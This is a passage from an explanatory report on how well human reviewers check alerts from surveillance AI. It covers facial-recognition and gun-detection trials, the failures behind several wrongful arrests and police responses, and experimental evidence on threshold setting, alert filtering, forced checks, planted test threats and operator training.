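| Essex Police, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| New Zealand supermarkets, 2024 | 225,972,004 | 1,742 | up to 534 | up to 0.0002% | up to 31% |

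The supermarkets in the last row, whose trial is described below, had the lowest error rate per face and by far the highest per alert. Their cameras scanned many people repeatedly, which lowered the rate per face, and few shoppers were on a watchlist, which raised the rate per alert. The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* and include only one error, which is too few to support any comparison.

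Officers in Western Australia had to review each alert before approaching anyone. According to the French technology site KultureGeek, they approached and questioned all nine people the system had wrongly flagged, and arrested none of them. The review of the pictures therefore caught none of the nine errors, which were resolved only when officers spoke to the people in the street. The force describes its threshold as conservative, so this result fits the experiments in which a strict threshold left mostly lookalikes, which volunteers found harder to reject.

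Another possible explanation is that the force calls an alert incorrect only after officers have spoken to the person. The nine errors would then exclude any false match that a reviewer rejected on the screen. The published results list 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, ten people who received welfare checks, and the nine errors. If nobody is in two categories, only five of the 292 alerts remain unexplained, so reviewers could have rejected few matches this way.

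The workload also varied greatly with the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the system scanned 223,749 faces and sent 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial. An internal evaluation will assess the system's performance. Arrests will be a poor measure of performance because half of the alerts concerned registered offenders and, according to KultureGeek, the force has not specified how many of the arrests resulted directly from an alert.

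Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black, BBC News reported. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the racial make-up of the crowds scanned. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half the people scanned were black, but about 0.2% of the time if 30% were. Ten errors are too few to measure the size of any bias, but others could check the force's claim if it published the estimated make-up of those crowds.

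### A two-person check in New Zealand supermarkets

The closest thing to a field test of the two-person check is a retail trial in New Zealand. From February to September 2024, the company Foodstuffs North Island used live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets to spot people whom staff had put on a store's watchlist after violence, threats or theft. Two trained employees had to verify each alert before anyone acted. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which held an inquiry alongside the trial, counted 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches. If staff judged the alerts correctly, about 69% were true matches.

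The remaining 534 alerts test how well the human check worked. RNZ reported in *New Zealand* (2025) that staff approached nine people after misidentifying them and asked two of them to leave. The inquiry found up to 13 verification failures, including cases in which staff approached someone without two people having checked the match.

Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, lists in *Guest post* a further 104 doubtful cases from the inquiry report, in which the stores' notes were unclear about the match, whether staff had approached the person, or both. That makes 117 possible failures among 1,736 alerts, a slightly different total from the official one. An unclear note is not evidence of a mistake, but the commissioner's office also recommended better records.

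These figures give a rough range for how well the check worked, assuming that all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and included every doubtful case. If all 117 got past the staff, the check stopped 417 false alerts, or 78%. If only 13 did, it stopped 98%. Either result is much better than in London's early trials, where reviewers caught about half of the known false alerts. A likely reason is that the staff had more time to check, since shoppers stay in the building for a while and pedestrians soon walk away.

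The range is uncertain because staff decided which matches to confirm, and nobody independent established who the shoppers were. Some of the 534 may have been real offenders whom staff failed to recognise or who left before anyone had checked. The trial also had no comparison with a single checker, so the second employee's contribution is unknown. As the company describes its procedure, two people must verify a match, but the second person does not have to decide without knowing the first one's answer. Face-matching experiments suggest that deciding independently is important.

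Foodstuffs raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% after false matches harmed two people, according to a law firm's summary, MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). The company calls this number an accuracy level, although nearly a third of the trial's alerts ended without a confirmed match. Foodstuffs also removed poor-quality pictures from its watchlists and improved its training. One serious misidentification had several causes, including the company's failure to check the quality of its watchlist pictures before the trial.

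The inquiry report, as quoted in Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, noted that no further harmful incidents followed these changes. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The company changed the threshold, the pictures and the training together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. There had also been only two such incidents before the changes, so a few months without a third could be luck.

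The commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Foodstuffs North Island has kept the two-person check and raised the threshold again, to 93%, according to its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The company's evaluator estimates that the system had prevented about 369 serious incidents by July 2026, but this estimate does not measure the effect of the check itself. According to Sagen, the evaluator thought during the inquiry that more approaches to customers probably meant more mistaken ones.

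To protect privacy, the system deletes the shopper's image at midnight on the day of the alert, which makes the check harder to audit. Head office keeps a record of the alert for three years, but without the picture. An auditor can see that two people confirmed a match but cannot look at the faces to judge whether they were right. Keeping a small random sample of images for a few days, under strict access rules, would allow a second opinion but somewhat reduce privacy.

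### A station where staff could ignore the alerts

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, ran video analytics on the old cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. It had agreed with the unions that supervisors and other staff could choose whether to use the alerts. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, lists more than 44,000 alerts, of which around 25,000 never reached a supervisor. Most of those 25,000 concerned fare evasion, which produced more than 300 alerts on some days. Revenue staff were supposed to acknowledge the fare evasion alerts, but there were too many, so TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically.

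The other 19,000, about 55 a day, went to the supervisors, who acknowledged just over 60%. The rate varied with the type of alert:

| Alert type | Alerts | Share that staff acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and anti-social behaviour | 720 | 63% |
| Safeguarding, such as standing beyond the yellow line or sitting for a long time on a platform bench | over 4,500 | 36% |

TfL based some of the safeguarding alerts on behaviour that had preceded suicide attempts, so the low figure in that row is worrying. But the figure counts clicks on a dashboard, and a supervisor could respond to an alert by asking the passenger over the loudspeaker to step back, without opening the dashboard. TfL noticed a large increase in such announcements.

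Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or even days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then had the system acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour. This lowered the recorded average without making anyone respond sooner, and an auditor would need to know whether a person or the software had entered each acknowledgement.

Staff objected to accurate alerts as well as false ones. TfL switched off the detection of unfolded bicycles and electric scooters because the software confused them with ordinary bicycles and children's scooters. It also switched off the litter alerts, which were very accurate, because a station with a regular cleaning schedule did not need an alert for each piece of litter. It dropped the alerts for one platform gate because the system correctly flagged the driver whenever a train ended its journey there. Night supervisors asked TfL to turn off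 every alert except "person on track" while the station was closed, since they already knew who was in the building.

Staff could mark each alert on the dashboard as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid. The second option separates harmless events from the software's mistakes. TfL's review gives the number of alerts staff acknowledged but not the totals for each option, so the trial's precision remains unknown. The counts also include staged incidents from testing.

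Use of the system declined in the later months. TfL reports that some supervisors were enthusiastic and used it on every shift, others used it occasionally and had forgotten their login details, and a small group did not want to use it. TfL suggests making the system essential equipment if it expands to other stations. That would probably raise the acknowledgement rate, but a supervisor who must click on 55 alerts a day can do so without looking at them.

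### The events that never became alerts

All of these counts begin with an alert, so they leave out listed people and wanted cars that passed unnoticed. Western Australia's system produced 283 correct alerts. If it recognised 90% of the listed people who walked past, it missed about 31; if it recognised 70%, it missed about 121. The published results, including the low error rate, would be the same in both cases. A police force could estimate the number missed by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras at random times.

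Police in Roseville discovered some of the cameras' misses because they were already looking for the cars, which were linked to mailbox burglaries, a break-in at a delicatessen and reckless driving. These cases show that the system misses wanted cars but not how often, since officers learn of a miss only when they have other evidence of where the car went.

TfL came closest to looking systematically for missed events. Its team staged incidents at the station and watched several hours of recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed. After the supplier retrained the software on those examples, it generated far more fare-evasion alerts. The earlier counts had therefore depended at least as much on what the software could recognise as on what passengers were doing.

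A lack of alerts can also mean that the equipment has failed. A few days after the Willesden Green system went online, staff noticed that expected alerts were missing, and the supplier traced this to a broken processor. On another occasion, the system was offline for several days because the SIM card in its router had used up its data allowance. TfL then introduced reports on whether each camera was online, which supervisors need to tell a quiet station from a broken system.

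## Incidents in which the human check failed

Official statistics show how an alert ended, but seldom who saw it or what each person knew at the time. Those details usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong and an inspector, a court or a newspaper reconstructs the events. Some details of the incidents below come from lawsuits, and courts have not tested all of the allegations.

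### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's Gun Detect, software that looks for firearms in the school system's camera feeds, flagged the object in Allen's hand. Police began to arrive nineteen minutes later, many with their guns drawn. They made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun.

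The timeline below combines Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* with details from the four students' November 2026 lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time (p.m.) | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at an image that the software had scored at 90%, and approved the alert |
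| 7:04 | The system | Sent the alert to school and police personnel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant | Saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | Sent a screenshot from the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 | The resource officer | Called the local police precinct, because it was after school hours |
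| 7:21 | Police | Dispatched officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer | Arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal acted on it. The system notified everyone who had received the alert of the cancellation, but the original message stayed on the principal's phone with its link to the video. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened that link and paused the video to enlarge the image. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general warned that anyone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text.

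The principal also had no role in deciding whether the alert was real. The district says it sends alerts to school administrators only for awareness and leaves that decision to its safety office. But The Baltimore Banner reported that the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then later clarified the account. The district told investigators that it had trained principals before switching the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district had no attendance logs.

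Any doubt the principal had did not reach the responding officers. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. But the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police department, so the department had both the cancellation and the call. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

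Omnilert's own reviewers had already let the false alarm through, though they stop most false alarms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged in the district's schools. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools needed a call to the police. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false, but that is an overstatement because some were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

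Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That policy is reasonable if a later reviewer can stop the response. At Kenwood, later reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but this only closed it in the software and did not stop anyone from calling the police. The AI Act's requirement that an overseer can disregard or reverse a system's output would not have prevented this, because the reviewers did reverse the output.

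The inspector general recommended sending alerts to fewer people, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and training staff twice a year. *Omnilert*, a case summary by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, goes further. It proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone. Because every police response has to go through dispatch, this check would apply no matter who requested the police.

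### A gun that raised no alert

In January 2025, a 17-year-old fatally shot a 16-year-old student and then himself in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software under a $1 million contract the district approved in 2023. The software did not flag the handgun before the shooting, so human reviewers had no alert to check.

Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the weapon had not been visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. A district spokesperson gave a similar explanation. A student grazed by a bullet sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it knew or should have known of limits related to camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility. The two sides' explanations for the missed gun overlap, and their dispute is largely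 over whether the company was open about those limits while it advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection before a shot is fired.

The lawsuit also cites changes to Omnilert's website after the shooting. As quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, the company added that its system is subject to false alerts and that human verification is meant to reduce them. Neither addition would have warned a school that the system could miss a gun.

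Staff who relied on the system were therefore relying on the absence of an alert, which can mean either that there is no gun or that no camera has a clear view of one. If Fraser is right, a guard watching the same cameras would also have missed the gun. The backup would have had to be something other than the cameras, such as a search at the door or a tip from a student. Only staff testimony could show whether anyone at Antioch relaxed such precautions because of the software.

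### Two wrongful arrests after face searches

When police search a database for an unknown face, they have weeks or months to check the result, so time pressure cannot explain the failures that follow.

In October 2018, a thief took five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's camera through their face recognition system, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams among its candidates. The resulting report carried a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams.

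The state examiner, the detective and the contractor had now all nominally confirmed the match, but all three had relied on the same poor footage. The line-up was also biased, because the software had chosen Williams out of millions of people for his resemblance to the man in the video, while the other five men were fillers. Anyone comparing the six with the video would probably pick him whether or not he was the thief. The police did not establish where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

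Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and one said the computer must have got it wrong. Even so, he spent about 30 hours in custody before his release on bond. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and accepted limits on its police that a federal court can enforce for four years. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, without independent evidence. The department also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The rule about line-ups matters most. A person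 had picked Williams out, so a ban on acting on the software's output alone would not have helped him.

The same sequence led to an arrest in New York in 2025. In February, a woman told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. The police ran camera footage through their software and put one of the candidates, Trevis Williams (unrelated to the Detroit case), in a photo line-up, where the woman identified him. They arrested him in April and held him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the case in July. The New York Times reported in August that Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the woman described, and that data from his phone placed him miles away.

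Here the witness had seen the offender, so her identification was better evidence than the contractor's in Detroit. But a witness can honestly mistake a close lookalike for the offender, and experiments on comparing strangers' faces suggest that this is easy to do. The height and weight were the useful check because the software had played no part in them, but the officers had both before the arrest and went ahead anyway.

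### The pattern of skipped corroboration

A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 suggests that the problem goes beyond one or two careless detectives. Reporters examined records from 23 police departments that had documented their face searches in enough detail. They found that 15 of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, with no other evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments had their own rules requiring such evidence. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", although face searches don't produce such a figure.

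The newspaper also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests then publicly known, including that of Robert Williams. In most of them, the police could have cleared the person before the arrest with ordinary steps like checking an alibi, comparing tattoos, or following up fingerprints and DNA. These steps don't require skill at comparing faces, so an officer who cannot tell two similar men apart can still rule one out.

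The 15 departments can't be used to estimate a national rate, because the sample included only departments whose records were good enough to examine, and many others keep none or would not release them. An arrest without corroboration is also not necessarily wrongful. Most police forces describe their human check as a written duty to corroborate, and the investigation shows that officers often failed to follow that duty for long periods without anyone in the department stopping them.

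### Shop staff who did not know the system could be wrong

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When a camera matched a customer, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a December 2023 case that employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others, told them to leave or called the police. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

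According to the FTC, the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled the watchlist with poor-quality images, and had barely told employees that a match could be false. Officers in Detroit had received a written warning of this. The company's employees also did not see the score that the software gave each match, so all alerts looked equally certain, and they had only a grainy picture to compare with the customer.

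According to the complaint, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry over five days, from more than 130 shops in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Anyone looking at the national log would have known at once that nearly all of them were wrong, but an employee who saw one alert in one shop had no way to tell. Nobody at the company had the job of checking the log, and some staff told customers to leave because of these matches.

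Rite Aid disputed the allegations, described the programme as a limited pilot that it had ended years earlier, and settled without admitting them. The settlement bars it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

### A motorcycle from Montana

On 2 August 2020, a number-plate reader in Aurora, Colorado, flagged a passing vehicle as stolen. Officers stopped Brittney Gilliam's SUV with guns drawn, ordered Gilliam and four girls, aged 6 to 17, to lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed some of them. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle whose Montana plate had the same number as the SUV's Colorado plate.

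The software had read the characters correctly, but the vehicle type and the state did not match the hotlist entry. The officers were behind the SUV before they stopped it and could have checked both in seconds. Police said one source of confusion may have been that Gilliam's SUV had been reported stolen earlier that year and recovered. If so, an outdated record appeared to confirm the match. In 2024, Aurora agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

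### Where the checks broke

Most of these incidents contain more than one breakdown, so the table lists some of them twice.

| Breakdown | What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | People acted on the output although contrary evidence was in front of them | New York, Aurora, Rite Aid |
| No independent check | Later reviewers relied on the same evidence as the software, or on a choice the software had made | Detroit, New York |
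| Correct check not passed on | Someone found the error, but the people who acted did not know | Kenwood |
| No authority to stop the response | Someone found the error but could not halt what followed | Kenwood, possibly Detroit |
| Nothing to check | The software raised no alert | Antioch |

The AI Act's clause on automation bias addresses over-trust, which explains only some of the failures listed. A Detroit detective who understood automation bias might still have thought a line-up was an independent test. At Kenwood, the safety staff showed no automation bias, and more training in recognising guns would not have changed the outcome.

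Lack of authority is harder to document than the others. The closest example is Kenwood, where reviewers could cancel an alert but could not block a separate call to the police. However, they may not have known about that call, so it is unclear whether they lacked authority or only information. In Detroit, Williams remained in detention after the detective's remark, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the officers in the room could have released him on the spot.

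The breakdowns also differ in who could have prevented them. One officer could have noticed that the vehicle was an SUV, not a motorcycle, but getting a cancellation to a dispatcher would have required the school district, the police and the vendor to work together.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

At Kenwood, three people correctly recognised a false alarm in two minutes. If the principal had not sent the screenshot, nobody outside the system would have heard of it. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than one in a hundred needed the police, so reviewers must have closed thousands of others without harm, and no newspaper reported those. A count of published incidents would therefore make human checks look far worse than they are.

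The eight known wrongful arrests are a minimum. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that police often do not tell defendants that face recognition led to their arrest. Defendants who do not know this have little reason to question the match, and those who accept a plea deal may never find out. The rate of wrongful arrests is also unknown, because there is no national count of arrests after face searches.

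Missed events are the least visible failures. The failure at Antioch became known because the student fired. If a student carries a gun past the cameras and takes it home again, the software has failed in the same way, but there is no alert, victim or lawsuit, and the school has no record of it.

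## Tests of design, staffing and training measures

After a failure like the one at Kenwood, the usual proposals are fewer alerts, clearer alerts and more training. Researchers have tested many such measures, mostly on students and online volunteers and only occasionally on professional screeners or monitoring staff. Some popular measures made no measurable difference. Others reduce operators' workload by dropping events before anyone sees them, which can improve a control room's figures without improving its security.

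### Raising thresholds and merging duplicates

A higher threshold costs almost nothing to introduce, but it makes the software miss more intrusions, which the earlier warehouse table did not account for. Signal detection theory, the standard model of decisions about uncertain signals, gives a rough estimate of how many more. Suppose the scores of harmless events and of intrusions form two bell curves of equal width. If the software catches 95% of intrusions with a 1% false-alarm rate, the centres of the curves are 3.97 standard deviations apart (1.645 + 2.326). Raising the threshold then reduces both the false-alarm rate and the share of intrusions caught.

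| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Alert precision | Review time a day | Intrusions missed a month, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 100 | about 2% | about 5 hours | 3 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | about 14% | about 35 minutes | 11 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | about 55% | about 7 minutes | 24 |

Real scores seldom fit the model this closely, so the table only illustrates the trade-off. The middle setting may still be the best of the three. Its 81% detection rate is better than the original setting's 95% if the original's 102 alerts a day lead the operator to ignore more than about one alert in seven.

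Cannes and Foodstuffs both raised their thresholds with real staff at the screens, but each made other changes at the same time, and neither measured how many more events the software missed.

Merging the repeated alerts in Los Angeles into one per listed plate would have cut the total by 88%. That is an upper limit, because a car that passes again the next day should trigger a new alert. The designer has to choose how long to treat alerts as repeats, and too long a period could hide a second intruder who climbs the same fence five minutes after the first. Merging also makes a mistake more serious, because one wrong click closes a group of, say, eight alerts that would each have given officers a chance to notice something.

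### Filtering by a second AI model

Developers increasingly put a second model between the detector and the operator. A small, fast model screens all the footage and passes only what it flags to a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words. In *Cerberus* (2025), the fast stage keeps over 95% of suspicious frames but also many normal ones. The vision-language model describes each remaining frame, and a third model compares that text with a list of candidate descriptions to decide whether to raise an alarm.

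Other versions differ in where the processing happens and what the system outputs. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) runs the small model near the camera and sends only selected videos to a central server. *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) derives a continuous score from the probabilities the vision-language model gives to its possible answers, so a user could set a threshold.

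These developers score their software on labelled footage, where real events are far more common than in actual use. About half of the surveillance videos in UCF-Crime, a popular test set, contain a crime or accident. Suppose a second model keeps 95% of real events and removes 90% of false alarms. On a test set split evenly between real events and false alarms, about 90% of the alerts it passes on would be correct. At the warehouse, it would receive 1.9 real intrusions and 100 false alarms a day and pass on 1.8 and 10, so about 15% of the alerts it passes on would be correct.

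Such a filter would still be useful. It would save the operator about four and a half hours a day and miss one more intrusion every ten or eleven days. Raising the threshold to get down to the same ten false alarms would mean missing one more every three or four days.

Filtering hides errors from the operator, who never sees the 90 alerts a day that the second model rejects and so cannot learn where it fails. A supervisor who reviewed a tenth of the rejected alerts would spend almost half an hour a day and find a wrongly rejected intrusion only about once every 105 days. Staging 100 intrusions in front of the cameras would reveal errors much faster, because the software and filter together would miss about ten.

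The output of a vision-language model can also mislead. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a basic prompt that tells the model to answer 1 for any deviant, abnormal or criminal behaviour and 0 otherwise. An operator who received only that digit could not tell whether the model had flagged a fight or a man asleep on a bench. A written description is more informative, but these models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, a fault known as hallucination. *VESSI* (2026), on using such models in surveillance and investigations, cites several recent papers on defining and detecting hallucination. Someone who reads "man carrying a rifle" before opening the clip may also be more inclined to see a rifle, as the students who saw a "same" label were more inclined to see one person. This is an inference from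 face matching. A trial with guards could test it by showing half of them the clip before the description.

### Alarms that show how likely they are

A graded alarm tells the operator how probable the event is. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared one with an ordinary alarm in a simulated chemical plant. Sixty paid participants placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds. Half had an ordinary red alarm, and the others had a graded system that split the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings. For every 100 containers, the graded system gave 16 alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 warnings, which were much less likely to be correct. Half of each group could also open the raw data to check an alert before acting.

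| Participants' response | Ordinary alarm | Graded system, red alarm | Graded system, amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raw data: acted on the alert | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Raw data available: acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Raw data available: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded system placed more correct orders whether or not they could check, but they made fewer wrong decisions about containers only when they could not check. A camera operator who can open the clip should therefore save time, with little change in accuracy.

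Participants saved time partly by acting on red alarms without checking them, and one in eight of those alarms was false. That may be acceptable when an alarm concerns a container that needs repair, but not when it sends armed police. Without raw data, participants also ignored more than two-thirds of the amber warnings, so the cry-wolf effect had shifted to the warnings, some of which signalled real events.

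The participants were not security staff, and they could remove all doubt with a one-click check, whereas a blurred clip usually leaves some. Critical events were also far more common in the study than intrusions are at real sites. In a control room, the main burden would be record-keeping. A raw score is not a probability, so to display a probability the site would have to know how often past alerts with that score, from that camera, had been right.

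### Explanations and forced checks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people catch more wrong advice if they have to think before accepting it. They showed online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. Some volunteers saw the advice and an explanation at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to click to request the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or record their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The researchers analysed data from 199 people.

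| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once, with explanation or confidence | 56% | 8% |
| Advice after a forced step | 57% | 27% |

Explanations and confidence statements did almost nothing to protect people from wrong advice. Forced steps cut the share who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48% and did not measurably reduce accuracy across all questions. But people working without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forced steps did not differ measurably in accuracy.

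The designs have different drawbacks. A 30-second wait on each of the warehouse guard's 102 daily alerts would add 51 minutes a day, and it would be far too slow for live facial recognition. Volunteers also found the forced designs more complex. The people who trusted and liked the AI most did worse when it was wrong, so a staff survey is a poor way to choose between designs. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, and a control room cannot count on all its staff being like that.

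*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a related approach, in which the AI gives only part of its explanation and people must work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in experiments on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and correcting short texts (210 people). A control-room version might mark the area of the picture that set off the alert without naming the event.

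The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues showed that having people record their own answer first is not enough if they can then change it. Software could keep the first answer and send disagreements to somebody else, which would take extra staff time only for those cases. Roseville made verification of number-plate alerts mandatory in real police work, but the city had no comparison group.

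### Planted threats

Screeners tend to miss very rare targets, so airports use threat image projection, which superimposes pictures of guns, knives or bombs on the X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, it makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats, and measures each screener's performance. When a screener spots a projected threat, the system notifies them that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

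Airports have used planted targets mainly to train and measure staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested in the laboratory whether they also help people find real targets. Scattering planted targets through a search task improved detection of the rare real ones. The researchers then examined whether the gain extends to targets that look unlike the planted ones and whether it depends on feedback. Both questions matter in a control room, where planted intruders would be of limited use if they only made operators better at finding intruders.

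At the warehouse, ten planted clips a day would take half an hour to review and raise the share of alerts worth opening from about 2% to about 11%. They would also let the manager measure how often an operator catches intrusions. If an operator caught 270 of 300 planted clips in a month, the measured rate would be 90%, accurate to within about three points. Real intrusions could not provide this measure, because only about 57 would raise an alert in that time, and the manager would learn that one had been wrongly closed only if someone found the damage.

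Planting test clips has risks. If the clips look artificial, operators may learn to recognise them and pay less attention to other events. The software must also identify a planted clip as a test as soon as an operator tries to forward it, so that nobody radios guards or police to respond to an event that never happened. Clips planted in the alert queue test only how operators respond to alerts. To test whether operators notice what the software misses, the manager has to plant events in the live video without an alert.

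### Breaks, rotation and limits on workload

*Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a best-practice guide from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, gives official British advice on the job, including the design of the room; the individual, including selection and training; and the organisation, including its culture, goals and management of staff. Professional Security (2014), a trade magazine, reported that the guide includes checklists with which outside assessors, such as police counter-terrorism advisers, can inspect a control room. Assessors can use them to find problems such as an operator with too many duties or a badly placed screen, but a good score does not prove that the room detects more.

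Most publications covered in *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a literature survey, give a maximum of 16 live images per operator, depending on how complex the task is. Some research suggests that the chance of detecting an incident falls substantially when an operator has more than 100 cameras. France's SNCF would need 700 people on duty at all times to stay within 100 cameras per operator, so large networks cannot meet that limit by hiring.

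Once software does the first watching, a limit on alerts is more useful than a limit on cameras. If alerts arrive at random and reviews average three minutes but vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait in minutes = 3 × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. At 10 alerts an hour (u = 0.5), an alert waits three minutes on average. At 16 an hour, it waits 12 minutes, and at 19 an hour, 57 minutes. Because delays grow steeply well before the operator is fully occupied, a site that needs a response within a few minutes must have enough staff that reviews take up only about half of their time. At three minutes a review, operators in Cannes could never have cleared their queue.

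Breaks helped Mackworth's watchers in the laboratory, but studies of airport screeners and breast-scan readers at work provide little evidence that fixed breaks are necessary. A five-minute break every half hour takes up a sixth of a shift, so a control room would need about one more person for every five posts. Rotating operators between live cameras, the alert queue and the radio costs less because they keep working, but the tasks must differ enough to relieve the monotony.

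### Practising with a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people that an aid can fail with also letting them see it fail. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

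In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. That fault was missed by 80% of the students who had only received the warning and 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the next unreported fault, the figures were 22% and 18% respectively. The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but at a security site such a failure could mean an undetected break-in.

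The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid reported a real fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Most of them had checked too few of the readings, but one in five had looked at everything needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, published in the same year, used the reverse training. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures were possible, but Bahner and colleagues reported that they were no more watchful when the aid gave no alert. A drill for camera operators would therefore need both clips in which an intruder triggers no alert and alerts that name the wrong person or place. The drill would take a few hours per person, mostly to prepare the material.

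These experiments had about a dozen students per group and tested them on the same day as the training, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts. They are still evidence against relying on a warning, because the students who missed the first unreported fault had the awareness that the AI Act's clause on automation bias describes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these experiments, in which practice with failures made the errors rarer but did not eliminate them.

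### Face-comparison courses and selection

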